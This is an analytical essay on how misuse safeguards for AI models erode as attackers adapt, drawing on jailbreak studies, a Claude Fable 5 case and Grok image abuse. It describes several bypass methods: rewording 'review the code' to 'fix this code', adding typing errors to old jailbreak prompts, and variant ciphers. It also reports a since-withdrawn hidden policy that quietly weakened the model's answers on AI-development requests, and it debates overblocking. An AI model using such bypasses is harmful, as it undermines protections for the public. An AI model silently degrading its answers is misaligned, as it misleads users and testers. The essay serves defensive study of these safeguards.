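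If the formula holds, a safeguard on a model that stays in service will weaken whenever a stronger attacking model appears, even if no one learns more about the safeguard. In the misuse model, the cost effect itself would shrink, which has no close parallel in Friedman's argument. If open-weight models are about six months behind, anyone could run an attacker as capable as the target about six months after the target's release. Replacing the target with a more capable model would restore the capability gap for a while.

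The competition between human attackers seems to contradict this, since a target's capability made little difference to its robustness there. Skilled people may still have been better at attacking than most models were at resisting, so a somewhat smarter target gained little. Or companies' safeguards may differ so much that they hide the effect of capability. In either case, a developer can't count on the next model being safer just because it is more capable.

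Developers can automate the search as well. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in the equivalent of one common chip, looking for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, this would cost about $1 million, far more than the $30,000 available to the novice in Clymer and colleagues' risk estimates. With the best jailbreak OpenAI found, the model completed 83% of a set of hacking tasks when blocking was turned off, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10%, and after further repairs it completed none.

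That zero is another result from a fixed attack. It shows that OpenAI closed one route, but the AI Security Institute kept finding others. OpenAI also reports that the share of prompt injection attempts its latest models withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI trained the newer model against an automated attacker and measured the improvement with the same kind of attacker, so a different one might do better.

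Automation reduces the time and skill an attack needs, but the attack can still need many tries. The search program in Nasr and colleagues' tests could make up to 800 tries per scenario, and the benchmark had no account bans. If a developer flagged every try and banned each account after ten, and each new account took an hour to set up, a full search would require 80 accounts and about 80 hours of setup, however fast the program was.

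## How developers respond: the case of Claude Fable 5

A developer who learns of a bypass can patch that technique, retrain the classifier on variants of it, block a wider range of requests, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw the model. Patching and retraining inconvenience ordinary users little when they work. The other options also stop people with harmless aims, so a developer has good reason to find out how much patching and retraining can achieve alone.

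### Rapid patching

A filter can still be useful after attackers find a bypass if the developer can repair it before they get much use out of that bypass. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on models that are now old. The paper took six known jailbreak methods, such as putting a request into cipher, and showed each defence one successful example per method. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, asking for other harmful things in the same style. The best defence retrained a classifier on these imitations and harmless prompts.

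The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants that the classifier had not seen, such as Morse code in place of another cipher. Much of this drop came from the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% succeeded when the classifier trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. A simpler defence, which searched requests for telltale patterns of text, also did well against the known attacks but lost much more of its effect against the variants. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before, because Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to limit such blocking.

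But Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and no attacker searched the retrained classifier for weak points. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the repair method might design attacks around it. The method also requires the developer to notice a successful attack soon afterwards, and it offers little protection if a single answer can do serious harm.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a somewhat harder test. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking its classifiers and split them by date. Training on imitations of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The attackers were changing their methods in response to the old classifier but never faced the retrained one, so this result also leaves out how they would have adapted to it.

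Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make the new classifier and another hour or two to evaluate it, though deploying it could take days. The repair also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. It expected some future attacks to defeat this kind of repair entirely and to require new defences, which could take weeks or months.

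Anthropic estimated that a highly effective universal jailbreak for weapons-related requests would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that limit, a new public jailbreak could appear every five to ten days if each repair takes one day, but only every 50 to 100 days if each repair takes ten.

In the misuse model's worked example, misuse is 20 per million when attackers know nothing about the safeguard and 80 when they know it fully. If attackers had a working jailbreak on 10% to 20% of days, misuse would average between 26 and 32. Fast repairs could therefore preserve most of the surprise effect for as long as the developer keeps making them. But Anthropic's estimate was a judgement, and it did not cover jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves.

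### The launch and the first jailbreak claims

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

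Anthropic also gave Fable a wide safety margin, so the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The company sorts hacking-related requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), are routine for security professionals but dangerous in other hands. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging and installing security updates. The classifiers are meant to stop prohibited and high-risk requests, but because of the margin they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones.

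The margin makes small bypasses less harmful. Someone who rewords a request just enough to slip past the filter gets an answer that Anthropic considered probably harmless, and has to go much further to reach anything dangerous. The drawback is that ordinary users get the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when the filter blocks them. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives some idea of the difference, reporting that Fable scored 53.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of general knowledge.

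The first public claim of a jailbreak came almost at once. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It said that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic was judging its own product. It also said that a review of recent use had found no successful bypass that produced dangerous content, though such a review can find only what Anthropic's monitoring detects.

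*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, a company that pays people for reports of jailbreaks. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. This static test shows that Anthropic had blocked most of the old jailbreaks. It provides little evidence of how hard new ones are to find, and 0DIN lost access to Fable before it could search for them for long.

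### The withdrawal and the Amazon report

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by withdrawing both models for everyone. A developer can quickly restrict access for one group of users only if it already knows who belongs to that group.

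The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy discussed the issue with US officials that day, though apparently as part of broader concerns about leading models. People close to the matter told the newspaper that government agencies had tested Fable and approved its launch only days before the release.

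The technique was simple. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, described the technique in an Atlantic interview quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. Fable refused when the researchers gave it deliberately insecure code and asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Anthropic says the researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

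In the terms of strategic classification, the user gave up nothing by rewording the request, because the new wording was as short as the old one and still produced a useful answer. But people who defend software send the same request every day. Moussouris called the result "the model working as intended". Another security expert, whom Willison also quotes, argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

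Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Applying that standard to every company, Anthropic wrote, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had never promised to prevent all jailbreaks. It had aimed to keep most of them narrow, make universal ones very expensive, and detect successful attacks quickly, which is why it stores Fable customers' data for 30 days.

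The government could reasonably reply that one demonstration shows only the least a technique can do, and that officials could not wait to learn the most it can do. Anthropic's later tests weaken this reply. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

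Nobody could misuse Fable while it was withdrawn, but attackers who wanted this kind of help had plenty of substitutes. Defenders also lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries, just as leading models were about to change how companies find and repair software flaws.

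On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier.

### The figure of over 99%

Anthropic trained the new classifier specifically on the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

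The figure comes from a static test of one technique that Anthropic already had. MELON blocked every fixed attack in testing, but some adaptive attacks got through. Whether the new classifier has the same weakness is unknown, but the earlier work on rapid patching suggests some caution. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the repair cut the success rate of known attacks to about 0.4% of its original level, but that of unseen variants only to 6.4%, a sixteenfold difference.

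If the same ratio held here, a technique that now works 1% of the time would have variants that work 16% of the time. An attacker who tried five variants would get through about 58% of the time if the attempts were independent. This is only an illustration, since Peng and colleagues studied different models and attacks, but it shows how a 99% figure could be accurate even though a bypass takes only a few minutes to find.

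A blocking rate also means little without the matching false-positive rate, because Anthropic could have blocked the technique in 100% of cases by refusing every request to fix code. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but its announcement gives no figure for the increase.

How much harm blocking prevents is also doubtful. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the attacker gets the answer from that model instead.

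The outside testing is more encouraging. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement concerns the whole set of safeguards and doesn't depend on the 99% figure. The old safeguards were the ones in place when the government ordered the suspension.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

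After the suspension, Anthropic argued that developers and governments needed a shared way to decide which jailbreaks matter. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Four scores determine the level. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth measures how many tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are.

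According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, which would make it CJS-0. The government had treated the technique as grounds for a recall. They disagreed partly over whether to judge a bypass by whether it works or by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the second approach, but that approach is also the better guide to harm.

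A jailbreak's level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft gives the example of a jailbreak used to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. Discoverability, however, tends to rise over time because techniques spread. A new jailbreak may therefore become more dangerous over its first weeks, as attackers share it, and less dangerous over the following months, as open-weight models catch up.

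The scale is supposed to guide how fast a developer responds. Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Ranking jailbreaks by severity also limits false positives, because a developer that patches every harmless bypass will block many ordinary requests for little benefit.

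### Whether blocking has to keep widening

In the misuse model, a developer whose safeguards have no cost effect has to keep strengthening them, which corresponds to ever-rising inflation in the Friedman-Phelps argument. Fable's wide margin and the extra false positives in July look like the start of this process.

An invented example shows when a developer has to block a wider range of requests. Suppose a classifier scores every request and blocks those above a cut-off. The scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests initially score 4 points higher on average. Attackers then learn to make their requests look more innocent, which narrows the gap, and the developer lowers the cut-off to keep blocking the same share of harmful requests.

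| Gap between average scores | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% |

This is the equivalent of accelerating inflation, and it soon makes the product useless. But the developer can also retrain the classifier to detect differences it used to miss. If retraining restores the gap to 4, the developer can return the cut-off to where it started. So the developer has to keep widening the blocking only if attackers narrow the gap faster than retraining can restore it.

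Anthropic's biology filters are the best evidence that blocking can narrow again. At launch, Fable blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this deliberately so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise filter. Waiting for that filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data.

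The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Users can now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and ordinary coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 5 by the time of the update. Fable therefore remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

An 85% fall in false positives in two months is hard to reconcile with the claim that filters must always get stricter. However, the starting rate was unusually high, and much of the fall corrected an excess that Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not publish attack success rates for the old and new versions. The update therefore shows that false positives can fall a long way, but it is less certain that misuse stayed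 as low as before.

The evidence on the other side is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic set Fable's wide margin before launch because the model was more capable than its predecessors, not because attackers had learned an older filter. The July classifier did respond to a bypass, but a government order forced Anthropic to act, and the company did not report any rise in actual misuse. The 2025 retraining experiment is closer to what the economic argument predicts. Retraining raised false positives by 3.6 points on one set of questions, and ten repairs with the same effect would take them from 17.9% to about 54%. An increase that large does not seem to have happened, since Anthropic's later classifier refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, although ordinary traffic contains far fewer difficult biology questions.

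Retraining can't help where the gap is zero, as when attackers and defenders both send "fix this code". For such requests, a developer has to accept some misuse, block honest users, or find out who is asking. Anthropic seems to be moving towards the last option. It says it will block high-risk dual uses in Fable until it has better ways to limit them to known legitimate users, and it plans similar arrangements for biologists. If these arrangements work, the developer can keep the filter strict for unverified users without repeatedly widening it for everyone.

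A developer can also hold back its next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. It did so because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The same essay also announced a separate six-week delay to the initial training of the next Claude model, which Anthropic moved from November to January, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

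The release pause only partly fits the inflation comparison. The required standard is rising, but Amodei attributes this to the models' abilities, and it would rise even if attackers learned nothing. A filter that lets through one dangerous request in a thousand may be good enough for a model that gives mediocre help but far too weak for one that outperforms experts, so safeguards may have to keep improving for as long as models do. In June, Anthropic had handled biology by blocking more requests. Doing so again would have been quicker than waiting for better classifiers, so the pause suggests that blocking more was not an acceptable solution by itself this time.

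### Hidden safeguards

In the economic argument, policy works through surprise, and a central bank that hides its intentions can keep people surprised for longer. A developer can likewise try to make a safeguard work for longer by hiding it. Anthropic hid a safeguard in Fable, although it targeted rival AI development rather than crime.

Fable's system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, revealed that Fable would give weaker answers to requests related to building leading AI models, and that users would not be told. Willison quotes the document as saying that the system would limit Fable's effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt or steering the model internally, rather than by switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

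Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a backlash within hours of the launch, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible, admitting that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

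Secrecy slows attackers down. An attacker who sees a block knows immediately that the request crossed the line, so ten well-chosen requests can distinguish between about a thousand possible rules, if each request rules out half of those that remain. Suppose instead that the system silently weakens its answers, and the attacker can tell a weakened answer from a normal one only 60% of the time. The attacker would then need about 65 tries per request to be 95% sure of each result, or 650 tries instead of ten. Because attackers learn the limits of a hidden filter more slowly, the developer may also be able to use a smaller safety margin and have fewer false positives. Anthropic's warning about false positives is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove it.

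The extra time would probably have been shortest against the users Anthropic most wanted to stop. A rival AI company can run the same task on several models, compare the results and notice that Fable does unusually poorly on one kind of work. An academic with a small budget would be more likely to accept the weak answer and draw a wrong conclusion from it.

Secrecy also affects far more people than the filter does. At 0.03% of traffic, the safeguard would weaken 300 answers in every million, but the people who received the other 999,700 could not be sure that their answers had not been weakened too. Users who can see a false positive can complain, reword the request or use another model. If it is hidden, they don't know to do any of this, and the developer loses complaints that would help it correct the filter. Outside testers would also have trouble telling whether a poor result reflected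 the model's real ability or a deliberate handicap.

For these reasons, the hidden version's drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit of a longer lag. Willison welcomed the change to a visible version but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether, while Fortune (2026) reports that the company defended them partly on national security grounds.

Developers can still keep some things secret without misleading their users. In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of which hacking-related uses Fable's classifiers should block and which they should allow, but it did not disclose how the classifiers recognise them. Honest users can see from the list why the system blocked their requests, and attackers learn little from it that they couldn't have learned from a few blocked requests.

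## What misuse figures from live use show

The misuse a developer measures can fall after it adds a safeguard even if people misuse AI as much as before. Attackers may have become better at hiding, or moved their misuse to another service. The mix of users may also have changed. If a model becomes popular in offices and the number of harmless requests doubles, misuse per million requests roughly halves even if the number of harmful requests stays the same.

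Hiding is probably the hardest of these to notice. Suppose true misuse stays at 80 cases per million requests. At first the developer's monitoring detects 90% of it and records 72 per million. Attackers then learn to spread their projects over several accounts and word requests more innocently, so the monitoring detects only 45%. Recorded misuse halves to 36 per million, but attackers are getting as much harmful help as before.

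A company that improves its monitoring has the opposite problem, because it can look worse even when actual misuse hasn't changed. If it goes from detecting 45% of the same amount of misuse to 90%, recorded misuse doubles.

### Attacks in two million conversations

The largest study of misuse in real conversations counts against the idea that attackers steadily escalate. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled about 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Nearly 90% came from LMSYS and WildChat, two sets of logs from public chatbots. The rest included conversations that people chose to share online and attempts to break models at two DEF CON hacking conferences.

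Creo and colleagues used software that scores text for toxicity. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. By this definition, 36,288 jailbreaks succeeded and 73,941 failed, so the model produced toxic text in about a third of the conversations where the user did.

They then measured the complexity of the conversations in a dozen ways, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how easily the text could be compressed. In a sample of about 104,000 conversations, jailbreaks hardly differed from ordinary use. Successful jailbreaks were slightly longer and used a slightly less varied vocabulary.

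Only WildChat had dates covering a long enough period to show a trend. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same. The toxicity of the answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed down, apart from a small rise in the last month. Creo and colleagues attribute both changes to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the chatbot. The June fall was modest. A random answer from after it was less toxic than a random answer from before it about 61% of the time, ignoring ties.

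This fits the pure Friedman-Phelps case poorly, because in that case the answers would have become toxic again. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that developers don't face an endless arms race against ordinary people.

But toxic text is an imprecise proxy for a jailbreak. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return counts as a successful jailbreaker, while someone who politely obtains a phishing email counts as a normal user. Attackers who learn to sound harmless therefore stop being counted, as in the detection example. The complexity measures would also miss attackers who replaced one trick with another of similar length.

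The collections also leave out conversations from ordinary private accounts, unless the user shared them, and from open-weight models that people run at home. Serious criminals have good reason to avoid a chatbot whose logs researchers publish. The study is therefore decent evidence that casual misusers don't adapt much, but weak evidence about determined attackers.

### Jailbreaks that people published in 2023

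People who write jailbreaks for others to copy seem to have responded more. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts got longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger security.

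This doesn't necessarily contradict Creo and colleagues, because they studied what people typed and Shen and colleagues studied what people published. Most of the publishers were amateurs too. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days, so a small group may have done most of the adapting. Some of its members also tried to keep their methods private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post prompts publicly, and one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

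Shen and colleagues also tested a selection of the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted.

| GPT-3.5 version and attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| March 2023, original prompts | 68.5% |
| June 2023, original prompts | 67.1% |
| November 2023, original prompts | 10.3% |
| November 2023, prompts with typing errors in 5% of words | 38.8% |

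Attack success fell by 57 points between June and November, but adding a few typing errors raised it again by 28 points. About half of the November safety gain was therefore a surprise effect that disappeared under even this crude form of adaptation. Attackers usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's success rate.

The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came inside an old jailbreak. OpenAI had apparently trained the system to recognise the prompts themselves, which would explain why small changes to the wording helped attackers so much. The success rates shouldn't be read as rates of serious harm, because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice. All three versions answered about 41% of the full set with no jailbreak, a higher rate than unaltered old jailbreaks achieved by November.

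A detector that nobody updates also gets worse. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. Piet and colleagues retrained one detector every week, and in the final month it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the fixed detector caught 94.5%. Both were set to flag one harmless request in a thousand. People had to label only the first month of data. After that, each week's detector labelled the new requests, and the researchers used those labels to train the next one.

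These figures suggest that the gain fades slowly, since the neglected detector still caught about 19 jailbreaks in 20 after nine months. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. They also simulated about 3,000 of the 3,900 attempts by drawing from 76 known jailbreaks according to how popular each was on a website at the time. The 5.5% therefore reflects changes in jailbreak use that were not a response to the detector. Attackers studying the detector would presumably have made it fail sooner.

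Self-labelling also works only while new attacks resemble old ones. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attack methods absent from its training data. It caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which took suspicious prompts apart and tested them on other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%.

### xAI's restrictions on Grok

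The best figures from before and after a real rule change concern images from Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. Grok has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns, so outsiders can see both what users ask for and what they get. This is rarely possible with other AI products.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. Around 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced further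 restrictions on 14 January to stop Grok from undressing real people in images.

The immediate fall was large. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of the images in a sample from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Since the total number of images had also dropped, the number of such images must have fallen by an even larger proportion.

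The cause of the fall is less clear, because those counts come from just before or around the announcement of 14 January. X may have switched on the new limits early, or the paywall may have caused most of the fall. The paywall certainly changed the mix of users, since verified accounts made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. The people using Grok in mid-January were therefore largely a different group from those using it in December, so the fall doesn't show that any particular user behaved differently.

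Later figures show the abuse continued. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. An AI model screened about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a person checked the 2,643 that the model flagged. In 1,526 conversations, about 3% of those screened, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The daily share varied, with one peak slightly above 6%.

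The figures of 53%, under 10% and 3% measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. AI Forensics counted everyone shown in minimal clothing, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests that succeeded, and say their data can't show whether abuse rose or fell after the restrictions. X had declined their request for official access to its data. No public series seems to apply one measure to Grok before the restrictions, just after them and several months later.

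The kinds of request that succeeded hint at adaptation. Conger and colleagues found in January that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, only 5% of the successful cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear. Far more involved a specific costume, which users often showed in a second picture instead of describing. Others involved a change of fabric or pose, and three-quarters of the successful cases combined at least two kinds of edit.

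This pattern would appear if users had learned what the filter missed. It would also appear if the filter blocked bikinis and little else, even if nobody had changed their requests, because the sample contains no failed attempts. A count of refused requests would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Where misusers went

X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app, so people who wanted such images could easily switch to those. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop that could be due to chance with so few requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused nearly identical requests.

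Some misusers may have moved to specialised sites. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, in which Grok posted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January. The other leading sites averaged 79 an hour combined, according to TechSpot. If even a tenth of Grok's output had moved to those sites, their combined output would have grown more than ninefold. A repeat count a month later would almost certainly have shown that increase, but none seems to have been published.

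Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made this kind of count in a related case, sexual deepfakes, in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. About a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for such material, shut down. The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks and used activity in each forum's other sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Actual activity was at or above that estimate on all three, and the increases lasted.

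The result is consistent with displacement, but it doesn't show that total activity stayed the same. Activity on MrDeepfakes stopped, and the study can't show how many of its users went to forums outside the three. On one of the forums, activity had begun to rise before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that these sites were taking anything down, so the study tests the effect of announcing a law more than the effect of enforcing it.

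### Bans and returning users

A few people often do much of the harm, which makes bans look attractive. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the abusive cases, and the nine most active for 20%, or about 34 cases each. *Grok'd*, CIR's analysis of posts from 7 January, before the restrictions, also found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse.

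Banning those nine accounts would cut cases by a fifth if their owners never came back, but abuse would hardly change if all nine returned the next day under new names. X could truthfully report nine bans in either case. A count of banned accounts alone, such as the 832 in Anthropic's study of malicious hacking, doesn't show how many people ran them or how many of them returned.

The cases companies publish of banned users returning can't settle this either, because a company can report only the people it recognises. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people, 500 return, and it recognises 100 of them. It records a return rate of 10% when the true rate is 50%. If it then gets better at recognising people, the recorded rate can rise even if fewer return.

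### What people do after a refusal

The earlier example with casual and determined misusers assumed that casual ones leave after a single refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested part of this assumption using existing chat logs from LMSYS and WildChat. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users wrote again after a refusal and after an answer, among requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky.

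Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough conversations for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the biggest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For one of these, GPT-3.5, the estimate was an increase of 8 points, but with large uncertainty. Kireyev attributes this increase to a group of persistent users who kept retrying the request.

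In each of these figures, users who give up partly offset users who try again. Suppose a refusal causes 25 of 100 users to leave when they would have carried on, and 15 others to retry when they would have left satisfied with an answer. The measured share who continue drops by 10 points, although the refusal changed what 40 people did. Kireyev also looked only at whether the same conversation continued, so somebody who opened a new chat or took the request to another company's model counts as having left.

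Refusals drive some people away, but we can't tell from these logs how many of them gave up on what they wanted. The moderation score threshold is also low, and many of these users probably had no harmful aim.

The number of people who switch models after a refusal is still unknown, but users clearly prefer an alternative to a refusal when they see both. Kireyev cites Pasch's 2025 study of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, compared with 8% for refusals on ethical grounds.

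*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety, so people might react differently to a safeguard. If they react the same way, a developer that keeps widening its filter can't rely on explaining its refusals to keep its users.

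### A study that could separate surprise from cost

A developer could measure how much of a safeguard's effect comes from surprise and how much from making misuse harder, though no company seems to have published such a study. The developer would start with a staggered rollout, switching the safeguard on for a random third of accounts immediately, another third after five weeks, and the rest after ten.

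If each period in the misuse model lasts one week, misuse in the first group falls from 100 per million to 20, then climbs back to about 70 by week five. The second group then gets the safeguard. If its misuse also starts at 20, attackers have to learn the safeguard for themselves, whereas a start at 70 means workarounds from the first group have already spread.

The third group is the comparison. By week ten, misuse is about 78 in the first group and still 100 in the third, and the gap of 22 is close to the true cost effect of 20. A comparison group also helps separate a safeguard's effect from the effects of outside events. When Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December, demand for such images surged, and a before-and-after count that week would have made almost any safeguard look useless.

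Attackers might open extra accounts in the group still waiting for the safeguard, which would raise misuse there and make the safeguard look better than it is. Assigning people by verified identity or payment card, instead of by account, would make this harder. A bigger objection is that the waiting group goes unprotected, which would be indefensible if the safeguard blocks help with weapons. In that case, the developer could compare a new safeguard with the old one instead of with no safeguard.

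To deal with hiding, reviewers would check a random sample of conversations every week, including ones no classifier had flagged, and apply the same rules throughout. The sample would have to be huge, because at 80 cases per million, finding 100 cases takes about 1.25 million conversations. An AI model could do the first pass, as it did for Fontana and colleagues, but it will miss more over time if nobody updates it. The developer could instead keep the whole sample and run each new detector on both old and new conversations, so that better detection would raise the count for every week and not just for recent ones. This would mean storing some conversations for months.

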